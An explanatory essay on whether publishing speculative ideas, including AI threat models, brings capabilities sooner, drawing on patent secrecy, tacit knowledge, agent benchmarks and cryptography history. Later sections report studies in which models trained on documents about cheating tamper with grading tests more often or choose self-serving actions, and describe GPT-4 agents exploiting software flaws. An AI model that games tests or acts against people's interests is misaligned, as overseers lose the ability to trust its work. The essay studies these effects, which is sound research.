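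For all patents together, he found no clear difference. But among organisations without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited later. There was no effect among organisations with contracts, possibly because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers and other trusted partners. An effect that appears only after dividing the sample deserves some suspicion, but this one grew fairly steadily with the length of secrecy, and there was no similar effect among patents that officials had reviewed and decided not to keep secret.

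American patents only began listing citations in 1947, so Gross also collected words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "radar" (in an application from March 1942), and counted how many later titles used them. Looking again at patents from outside the contract system, he found that words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than words from public ones, but words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 spread more. Fewer than 100 of the new words came from secret patents, so this is supporting evidence at best.

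The loss was temporary. Patents with short secrecy were more likely than those with long secrecy to be cited by inventions filed three or four years after them, but the difference then faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions. People used the ideas once they could. But if all the missing inventions had only been delayed, the patents with long secrecy should eventually have become the more likely to be cited, and he doesn't report that they did.

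The result is harder to interpret because secrecy orders also blocked patents and open sales, which left inventors with much less to gain from their work. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Some follow-on inventions may therefore be missing because the original inventors stopped pursuing them. But the fall in citations came from other people's patents, while companies went on citing their own secret inventions as before. Outsiders could no longer read about the inventions, or buy them and take them apart.

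### Du Pont's catalogues

Nearly all of this evidence concerns patents and papers. To find out whether secrecy also kept products off the market, Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. Du Pont was then the largest American chemical manufacturer and had the most secrecy orders of any company. The catalogues were from 1938, 1944, 1946, 1949 and 1955–56.

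About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The products seem to have been missing for at least a few years, and to have reached the catalogue within about four years of the orders ending. Du Pont may have been holding back its own inventions or unable to license other people's. Gross also can't rule out that another company was selling something that did the same job. The delay came from a ban on disclosing inventions, which made them hard to sell, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if chemists had merely been unable to read about them.

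### Did the secrets stay secret?

If the information leaked anyway, the secrecy orders would be a poor test of what happens without disclosure. Gross checked for leaks by looking for words from secret patent titles in the full text of other patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. He compared them, year by year from 1935 to 1955, with new words from public patents.

Until 1945 he found no difference between the two groups in either place. As the orders ended that year, the use of words from the secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump. The secret inventions were mostly more important, so one would expect people to write about them more once they could. The timing suggests that the orders had been holding people back from doing so.

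The test detects leaks well, but it can't rule out that other people had the same ideas. Someone who reached the same invention independently might have called it something else. If they applied for a patent, they would probably have received a secrecy order too, and military censorship covered much of the remaining research. An author who withholds an idea about AI can't stop other people who think of it from publishing it.

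### From patents to speculation

The patents in these studies had to describe inventions in enough detail for others to reproduce them, while speculation usually leaves the hardest part for the reader to work out. The results suggest that this detail matters. Patent libraries had the strongest effect in chemistry, where it is difficult to be vague about a formula. Baruffaldi and Simeth found that publishing a year earlier raised citations by 15% in fields where a single patent tends to cover a whole invention, and by 9.3% in fields where the description is spread across several patents. A rough sketch would presumably have a smaller effect than either.

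Earlier publication also mainly helped people already close to the subject. Citations from patents in very similar technical categories rose by 9%, while citations from the least similar patents did not change noticeably. A description of a speculative AI system may have very few readers who are that close to its subject.

The studies also differ from the AI case because the invention in a published patent already exists, and economists measure how soon the next one follows. For a speculative capability, we want to know when the described capability itself will first exist, which none of these studies measured.

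More citations may not mean that important technology arrives sooner, either. After the 2000 law, inventors cited each other faster, but they also seem to have patented smaller advances. Hegde and colleagues found that owners became less likely to pay to keep their patents in force, and that new patents drew on a narrower range of earlier work. A field could produce follow-on patents several months sooner without its products reaching anyone earlier.

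Given these differences, the earlier figure of a quarter to two-thirds of a month can serve as a rough upper guide. Suppose someone publishes a speculative idea a year before anyone else would have. If it worked like a complete patent, follow-on work would begin three to eight months sooner. A bare suggestion should usually have a smaller effect.

It could occasionally do more. A patent can keep others from building on an invention for up to 20 years, while nobody needs permission to try out an idea from a blog post. The twin study may also understate the effect of publication, since it measured only the effect of adding an American copy to a European one. These points matter most when any competent engineer could build the invention once they had the idea. They matter less when making the idea work is the hard part, because a description may leave nearly all of that work to the reader.

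## What does a reader still need in order to build what is described?

In January 1970, British physicists read in *New Scientist* that a Canadian defence laboratory had built a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Journal articles began to appear that summer. British laboratories could therefore read about a working TEA laser and afford to copy it.

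In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all had contact with one that already had a working laser, through a visit, a telephone call or someone moving between the two.

Collins found most of these laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser, which could miss someone working alone and only from articles. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and looked for papers citing the original work. None of these revealed a laboratory he didn't already know about.

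Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Researchers at competing British universities would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more.

Other gaps existed because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Another received equations for the shape of a metal part, got the impression that it had to be extremely precise, and found it impossible to make. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had got its laser to work with the same part filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months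 and £2,000 by talking to each other.

Sociologists call much of what was missing *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people learn by practice or personal contact and find hard to write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition covering knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The "perhaps" matters because somebody who knew that banister rail was good enough could have written it down. A later article on the TEA laser did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

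Without tacit knowledge, scientists can take a long time to repeat a result. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

But a laboratory can also build a device without a written description. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the TEA laser, and Collins conceded that someone could reinvent the device without reading about it.

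Nobody yet has the practical skill to build a speculative capability, so the reader has no laboratory to ask for help. The reader is in the position of the Canadians, who had to work by trial and error while others told them the principle could not work.

### Designing a bomb and building one

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. If everyone stopped designing them and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted to build them again would have to reinvent part of the work, even if it had all the documents.

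Their best example is the wartime American project. They wrote in The Independent that its physicists had expected producing the nuclear material to be harder than turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

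Tacit knowledge was probably less of a barrier to designing a nuclear weapon than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument might suggest. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them for a credible design using only unclassified sources. They produced one, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But the physicists knew that such weapons worked, which the first designers did not, and they didn't have to build anything.

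A builder needs much besides knowledge, and a better description wouldn't supply it. Dennis begins *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* by listing what a country would need, besides the will, to build a nuclear weapon. The list includes nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in several fields, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

### Computing power, data and staff

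AI is easier to copy than a laser in one respect, because software can be duplicated exactly. A laboratory that releases its code reveals many small decisions that a physicist copying a laser might have had to learn by visiting another laboratory. But someone who wants to train a new model still has to pay for the computing.

Training even a small language model takes a fair amount of computing. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or a little over eight days on 100 of them. At $2 an hour, the rate Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) use for their own costs in *RECLAIM*, that comes to about $40,000 per model.

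A leading model costs far more. The amount of computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. Qwen3.8, a large Chinese model released in August 2026, uses 95 billion parameters for each token. Suppose that a model of this size read 40 times as much text as the small ones:

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{95}{6.9} \times 40 \approx 11 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

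Training a new model on this scale would cost about $22 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and any later training. An idea that requires such a model can have thousands of readers but only a few dozen who could try it.

Many AI capabilities don't require a new model. An engineer might build a system that negotiates house sales by connecting an existing model to email and a database of properties. The engineer might still lack data, such as records of real negotiations, which estate agents have and most engineers don't. A description of this system could be useful to far more people than a description of one that requires a new model, because many more could afford to try building it.

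Staff may be getting easier to replace. Salunkhe and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers at both companies increasingly leave experiments to AI agents, models that can use a computer and work through a long task on their own. The researchers still decide which results to trust. If agents can also fill in what a paper leaves out, a description could be enough for people who lack the skill to build from it themselves.

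### Can agents build from a paper?

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves. They could search the web but could not use the original code. They also received notes in which the papers' authors clarified points that the papers had left unclear.

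One of the authors of each paper helped to break the work down into small requirements, 8,316 in total. Some are about whether the agent wrote the right code, some about whether the code ran, and others about whether the results matched the paper. A separate AI model marks each requirement as passed or failed. The requirements form a tree, and the score at each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

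$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on part $i$ and $w_i$ is that part's weight. Suppose writing the code has a weight of 3, running it 1 and matching the result 2. An agent that writes perfect code but never runs it would score 3/6, or 50%, without reproducing anything.

In the main test in 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other models scored less than 10%. Most agents often stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers prevented o1 from stopping early and changed its instructions, its score rose to 24.4%.

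They also recruited eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

The scores are much higher now. In August 2026, Qwen, the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, published results for a version of PaperBench that marks only the code. Its own Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 88.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 80.3%. The comparable figure from 2025 is o1's 43.4%, since the 21.0% was for the full test. The comparison is still loose because Qwen used a different AI model as the judge, and newer models may have seen the original code in training, as it is online for nearly all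 the papers. Still, the improvement is so large that leading models can probably now write most of the code for a paper they are given.

Writing the code is often not enough to get the result. Salunkhe and colleagues set a stricter test in September 2026. They chose one central result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, and an agent had to reproduce that number within a set tolerance, using whatever the original authors had released.

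When papers came with code, data and a trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. Without the trained model this fell to 27%, and without the code to 15%. The groups contained different papers, so other differences between them may explain part of the fall. But the fall fits the laser story, in which a written account left out much of what people needed.

These figures probably understate what agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested only four models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. A shortage of computing power had little to do with the failures, since the failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance.

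People also find this hard. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

### A finished paper and a sketch

An agent that reproduces a paper has a method that already worked for someone and a published number to aim for, though the agents in RECLAIM often failed to check their work against the paper's numbers. A speculative sketch has no earlier success or published number behind it, so if the first attempt fails, the agent can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or the idea was wrong.

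Several newer tests remove some of this help. EXP-Bench gives agents a research question, a rough description of a method and some starting code, but not the paper. In FIRE-Bench, as *NatureBench* (2026) describes it, agents get only broad questions taken from papers and have to rediscover the findings. Both tests are closer to building from a sketch, but they use questions that somebody had already answered. A speculative description may involve a question that has no answer.

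Judging whether an agent has succeeded is also harder when there is no number to match. In another test, Scientist-Bench, agents receive a description of a method, and an AI judge compares their work with the original human paper. The share of the agents' papers judged to match the human standard ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model did the judging.

AI agents could make up for a vague description by trying many versions of it. Suppose a sketch leaves five choices open, with four options for each, and only one of the $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations works. A person testing one a day might need almost three years, whereas 100 agents that each took an hour per test would finish in about ten hours.

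But if each test meant training a small model for $40,000, trying every combination would cost about $41 million, and a description that settled the five choices would save nearly all of that. Agents can therefore best replace a detailed description when experiments are cheap and it is obvious when one has worked.

### With and without the description

Computer security offers a more direct measure of how much a description adds, because a software attack either works or doesn't. When someone finds a flaw in a program, a public database often lists a short description of it, usually without instructions for exploiting the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 known flaws. With the public description and up to five attempts, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of them. Without the description, it exploited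 one flaw (7%).

The nine other models tested all scored 0% even with the description. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that readers of middling ability gain the most. The weaker models couldn't use the description, while GPT-4 could use it but rarely succeeded without it.

A later test, *CVE-Bench* (2025), found a smaller difference. Agents succeeded on up to 13% of flaws without a description and up to 25% with one. When allowed five attempts, one agent did slightly better without descriptions because it could find easier flaws than the ones described.

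By 2026, the strongest models no longer needed a description of a flaw to exploit it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Nobody seems to have repeated Fang and colleagues' comparison using a model this strong, so it isn't clear how much a description still helps. If the model nearly always succeeds without one, a description can't raise the success rate much, though it could still save time. People using weaker models would probably gain more.

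These descriptions also covered real flaws that someone had already confirmed. A speculative description might send an agent looking for something that isn't there, so a typical one would probably provide far less than GPT-4's gain of 80 percentage points.

Agents also change how much time a description can save. In the earlier example, a published design cut the time to a working version from 14 months to 12. If agents did all of this work four times as fast, it would take three months with the design and three and a half without it, so the design would save about two weeks instead of two months. But if the extra two months were spent waiting for someone else to have the idea, and agents sped up only the building, the design would still save two months.

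### Descriptions as training text

A description can also influence AI without any engineer acting on it. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes essays and stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on enough of these might become more likely to behave the same way.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. The researchers generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one describing it as always cheating when it could and the other as never cheating. The documents discussed reward hacking in general terms but gave no examples of a model doing it. The researchers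 then trained several models on one set or the other.

In the largest model, the documents about cheating raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the other set lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The documents about cheating produced no increase in one model, and the researchers didn't know why.

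Developers normally give a model further training to turn it into a helpful assistant. When Hu and colleagues did this, the increase in the most serious behaviour, tampering with tests, disappeared. Milder kinds of reward hacking still increased slightly, though some increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also used far more text than anyone would write about one idea. The set about cheating contained roughly 150 million tokens, and most of the change came within the first 59 million. Those 59 million tokens are roughly 44 million words, or nearly 9,000 essays of 5,000 words each. The models processed the whole set together at the end of their basic training, which Hu and colleagues say made the ideas artificially prominent.

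Tice and colleagues came closer to normal conditions by varying the text that models were trained on from the start. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's interests at people's expense. Some of the situations came from *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI might develop. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. When the researchers filtered most writing about AI out of the training text, the rate fell to 31%.

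They also tried adding millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the figure from 45% to 51%, and documents about AI systems behaving well lowered it to 9%. The harmful effect did not extend to questions about situations that the added documents didn't cover. On those questions, the model given documents about bad behaviour chose the bad action 40% of the time, no worse than the ordinary model. The model given documents about good behaviour chose it 6% of the time.

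After further training as an assistant, the model whose earlier training included the extra documents about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the improvement may not last. According to a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, the models drifted back towards their earlier tendencies after some more training on harmless material.

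Both studies concern how models tend to behave rather than what they are able to do. A model that cheats more often hasn't necessarily learned to do anything new, and Hu and colleagues found that training on their documents made the models slightly less capable. So neither study suggests that describing a capability makes it arrive sooner. A model might learn something useful from a detailed technical design and pass it on to its users, but these experiments didn't test that.

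### Should threat models stay private?

The Anthropic study prompted a suggestion that people stop publishing new *threat models* (accounts of how an AI system might cause harm) and instead send them privately to the few organisations able to act on them. That would keep the accounts out of training data and away from anyone who might want to build the system described.

One objection is that a single author writes too little to matter. The harmful effects in both studies came from millions of words, and filtering made a 14-point difference in Tice and colleagues' experiment by removing almost all internet text about AI. Leaving out one essay would presumably have no measurable effect. The objection is weaker if thousands of people discuss the essay, or if everyone who writes about AI risk follows the same policy.

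Secrecy would also shut out researchers outside the major laboratories, and people often find the mistakes in a threat model through public discussion. Developers are more likely to know about a new threat if someone has published it, and they may then be able to train their models against it. This only helps if the effects of that later training last, and the drift in Tice and colleagues' models casts some doubt on that.

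Adding good examples may also work better than removing bad ones. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, without removing any training text, reduced the rate of bad choices to 9%, compared with 31% for filtering. It also lowered the models' average score on seven standard tests of other abilities by at most four percentage points.

Authors can also try to keep a threat model out of training data without hiding it from people. A forum could show certain posts only to logged-in users, which would stop many programs that collect training text, and developers could filter out such posts. Neither measure would stop an engineer from reading a post and trying to build what it describes.

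## How soon would someone else have had the idea?

Describing an idea openly can save at most the time other people would have taken to think of it themselves. It may save less if builders are also waiting for something else, as satellite builders were waiting for rockets.

### A simple model

Suppose that $n$ research groups could each have the idea, and that each has the same chance of having it at any moment, at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. At a rate of 0.1, a single group would take ten years on average. If the groups work independently, their rates add up, and the chance that nobody has had the idea after $t$ years is

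$$P(\text{nobody by } t) = e^{-n\lambda t}$$

If $n$ groups each have the idea at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the average wait until one of them has it is $1/(n\lambda)$ years. At a rate of 0.1, the average wait is two years with five groups and about ten weeks with fifty. On average, a description published today could save at most this much time.

The actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. With five groups, there is a 39% chance that somebody has the idea within a year and a 14% chance that it takes more than four years.

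Economists similarly assumed in their early models of patent races that a company's past research had no effect on its current chance of success (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017, *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*). But real research builds up, so if several groups have been getting closer to an idea for years, the remaining wait may be much shorter than the formula suggests.

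Groups may also share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all fifty groups hold a mistaken belief that makes them ignore the idea, and that the wait would then average 20 years:

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 20 \approx 2.2 \text{ years}$$

Half the time, somebody would still have the idea within about two months. But the average wait is now eleven times as long as before, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case where everybody misses the idea. If nobody is looking for the idea, $n$ is zero, and hiring more researchers makes no difference unless some of them start looking.

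Nobody can observe $n$ or $\lambda$ directly for an undiscovered idea. The best available evidence is how often people have made the same discovery independently.

### Multiple discoveries

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples". He thought they suggested that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are focused on the problem. He had earlier argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, other scientists repeated many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish left unpublished when he died.

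Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples shows that independent discovery happens but not how common it is, because the list leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Merton also noticed that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, they can't work out $\lambda$. Merton warned that if funders supported only one group per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

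Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, similarly argued that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at about the same time. One reason he gave is that inventors respond to the same events. When batteries suddenly become cheaper, many people think of putting them in portable devices.

Lemley relied partly on Ogburn and Thomas's list, which leaves out inventions that had only one inventor. He also cited evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But companies sue only when somebody else has a similar product, so these lawsuits can't show how many inventions had only one inventor.

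Lemley also cited the histories of famous inventions as evidence. John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed several of these histories, including those of Edison, Watt and the Wright brothers, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). Lemley defended his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

It is hard to decide what counts as the same invention at the same time. Lemley cites a history that names eight inventors of the steamboat, but Robert Fulton patented his decades after some of the others. That is good evidence that steamboats would have been developed without Fulton, but a description that brought them forward by decades would still have mattered a great deal. How broadly the invention is defined also matters. By Lemley's account, several people developed the light bulb, and Edison's contribution was a better filament. Many people may reach a broad idea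 at about the same time while only one of them finds the part that makes it work well.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles instead of relying on famous examples. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if later researchers cited them in place of the same earlier paper and they had each displaced it independently. Merton's model used a Poisson distribution, which would fit if every discovery had the same average number of discoverers. The actual distribution had a long tail, which suggests that some ideas have far more potential discoverers than others. Papers that replace the same older paper may contain different discoveries, so some of these multiple discoveries may not be real.

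### Rival patents

Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office could hold an *interference*, a proceeding to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets 0.02%.

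That is almost certainly too low, because two pending applications normally had to be filed within three months of each other to qualify. Thompson and Kuhn add that an interference typically cost more than $650,000 in lawyers' fees, so few inventors would have pursued one over a minor patent.

Thompson and Kuhn looked instead for races, meaning pairs of applications filed close together where an examiner had rejected claims in one because the other had already made them. They found that 10% to 11% of patents were in a race, about 500 times Clancy's figure. This measure misses companies that gave up before applying, but it also counts partial overlaps. The loser of a race usually still gets a patent on whatever the winner hadn't claimed. The share of complete inventions with a rival inventor is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

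Patent races were most common in computing. According to MIT Sloan (2020), 16% of computing patents were part of a race, compared with 13% in communications and 5% in biotechnology.

Rival inventors are also less independent than the model assumes. Ganguli and colleagues found that pairs of rivals were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely to live in the same area as similar pairs of inventors who weren't rivals. In one case, Larry Blake and a team at Allergan both claimed the same way of attaching supports to artificial lenses for the eye. Blake had recently consulted for Allergan on a different project, and an employee testified that "anyone could go in and out of the building freely". Kingston (2004) examined 371 interference files and found that simultaneous invention rarely came from individuals' spontaneous insights. If fifty groups hear the same conversations and work from the same clues, the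 formula should count them as fewer than fifty independent groups.

### Scientists beaten to publication

The most complete count comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They must deposit each structure in a database before publishing it, and the database keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) therefore covers completed projects that never led to a paper, which a search of published work would miss.

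Teams counted as racing if they deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see the others' results. In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure on 27 March, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one on 3 April. Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 races, involving 5% of all projects. Scientists who answered a survey overestimated the chance of being beaten between submission and publication, putting it at 27% when the actual figure was 3%.

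Clancy combines an earlier version of this study with other evidence, including a 1966 survey in which 1.2% of academics said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. He estimates that a typical project has a 2% to 3% chance of being beaten, and treats this as the chance per year. If that chance stayed constant after the original researcher gave up, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else would publish the idea in the next 20 years.

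This may be too pessimistic about rediscovery, because the 3% in structural biology covers much less than a year. Teams usually deposit a structure only two to six months before its release. If a rival had a 3% chance of publishing in every four-month period, the chance that nobody did so in 20 years would be

$$0.97^{60} \approx 0.16$$

The average wait would be about 11 years. The true figure could be shorter, because rivals often start at about the same time, so one team may be most likely to publish just as another is finishing. The count also leaves out teams that heard they had been beaten and stopped before depositing anything.

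Promising ideas attract more competition. Papers from the races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that the projects with the highest scientific potential drew the most competitors. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea had a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody found it in 20 years would be 12%.

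But scientists have to recognise that an idea is important before they compete over it. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to go undiscovered for a long time are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered. We can't learn much about these from structural biology, because everybody can see which proteins remain unsolved, and each has a right answer. With a speculative idea, the hard part may be thinking of the question.

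Mathematics during the Cold War gives some indication of how long such ideas can take. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation and specialised in different subjects. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everybody in America who might know the answer. When contact improved around 1990, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

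### Public-key cryptography

Once an idea is public, nobody can discover it independently, so researchers can rarely tell how long rediscovery would have taken. Secret research provides some exceptions. In cryptography, government agencies and companies have kept discoveries hidden while academics worked on the same problems, and have later revealed when they made them.

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. In the best-known method, RSA, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can use this number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the original primes, which are very hard to work out from the product.

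Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, got there first. One of them, Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, gives dates for both the secret work and the public work:

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or suggestion that encryption could work without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
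| Encryption using two large primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (RSA), 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 3 months |

The results were almost the same. Cocks's method was a special case of RSA, and Diffie and Hellman's way of agreeing on a key matched Williamson's except for one extra restriction. The last gap is probably too short, because Williamson wrote up his idea long after he had it. The idea came sometime after 21 January 1974, the date of an earlier scheme, so the true gap could be almost three years.

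Before Ellis's proof, hardly anyone was looking for such a method. It seemed obvious to everyone, he writes, that secure communication required some secret knowledge, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". He changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 by an unknown author. It proposed that the person receiving a telephone call could hide the caller's speech by adding noise to the line, then subtract the noise. Nobody had used the system, because it was impractical, but about 25 years later the report gave Ellis the idea that the recipient could take part in the encryption.

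GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method, while public researchers got from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA in ten months. This fits the idea that publication increases $n$ by letting more people work on the problem, but it is only one comparison, and the public researchers may just have been lucky or had better tools.

A single gap is also weak evidence of the average wait. If rediscovery happened at a constant rate, a wait of 3 years 4 months would be statistically compatible with an average of anything from 11 months to more than a century. The rate almost certainly rose during the 1970s, though, as businesses began to need their own cryptography.

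### Differential cryptanalysis

A method of breaking codes, called *differential cryptanalysis*, stayed secret for much longer. It compares the encrypted versions of two messages with a known difference between them to find clues about the key. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, writes that his team at IBM knew of the technique as early as 1974 and designed DES to resist it.

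IBM published the cipher but kept the reasons for its design secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Publishing the reasons would have revealed the technique, which could break many other ciphers.

Public researchers began to find differential cryptanalysis 14 years after IBM did. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the technique the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew it. Coppersmith's team had kept quiet about it for 18 years when he told Biham and Shamir, who mention this in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

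The technique went fourteen years without public discovery, and then three sets of researchers produced work on it in two years, so the rate of discovery doesn't look constant. FEAL may have helped by giving researchers an easier target. IBM had strengthened DES against the technique, so anyone who tried it on the full cipher would have had little success and might have given up.

These cases probably make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. Ellis says that agencies normally reveal their secrets only when they can gain nothing more from keeping them. Once outsiders have published the same idea, an agency has less reason to hide it, while an idea that nobody else has found may still be secret. GCHQ's work became public only in December 1997, more than 20 years after outsiders made the same discoveries. GCHQ's researchers also had not thought of the different kind of public-key method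 that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman presented in October 1977, though Ellis notes that such methods turned out to be weak.

### Obvious and unusual ideas about AI

Many speculative AI ideas are obvious extensions of current work, such as giving a new model more tools or applying a known training method to a new task. Thousands of people follow the same model releases and think about what could come next. If only fifty groups each had such an idea at a rate of 0.1 a year, the first would have it in about ten weeks on average, and the rate for an obvious idea is probably much higher. Computing accounts for a large share of patent races, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026. Both facts also suggest that someone else would soon have the idea. Describing an obvious extension can therefore probably save weeks or months, though this doesn't settle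 whether an author is excused for publishing a dangerous one.

Someone else could take years to have an unusual idea. If only two groups were in a position to have it, each at a rate of 0.05 per year, the average wait would be ten years. The idea of public-key cryptography may have been this rare in 1970, when most experts believed it couldn't work.

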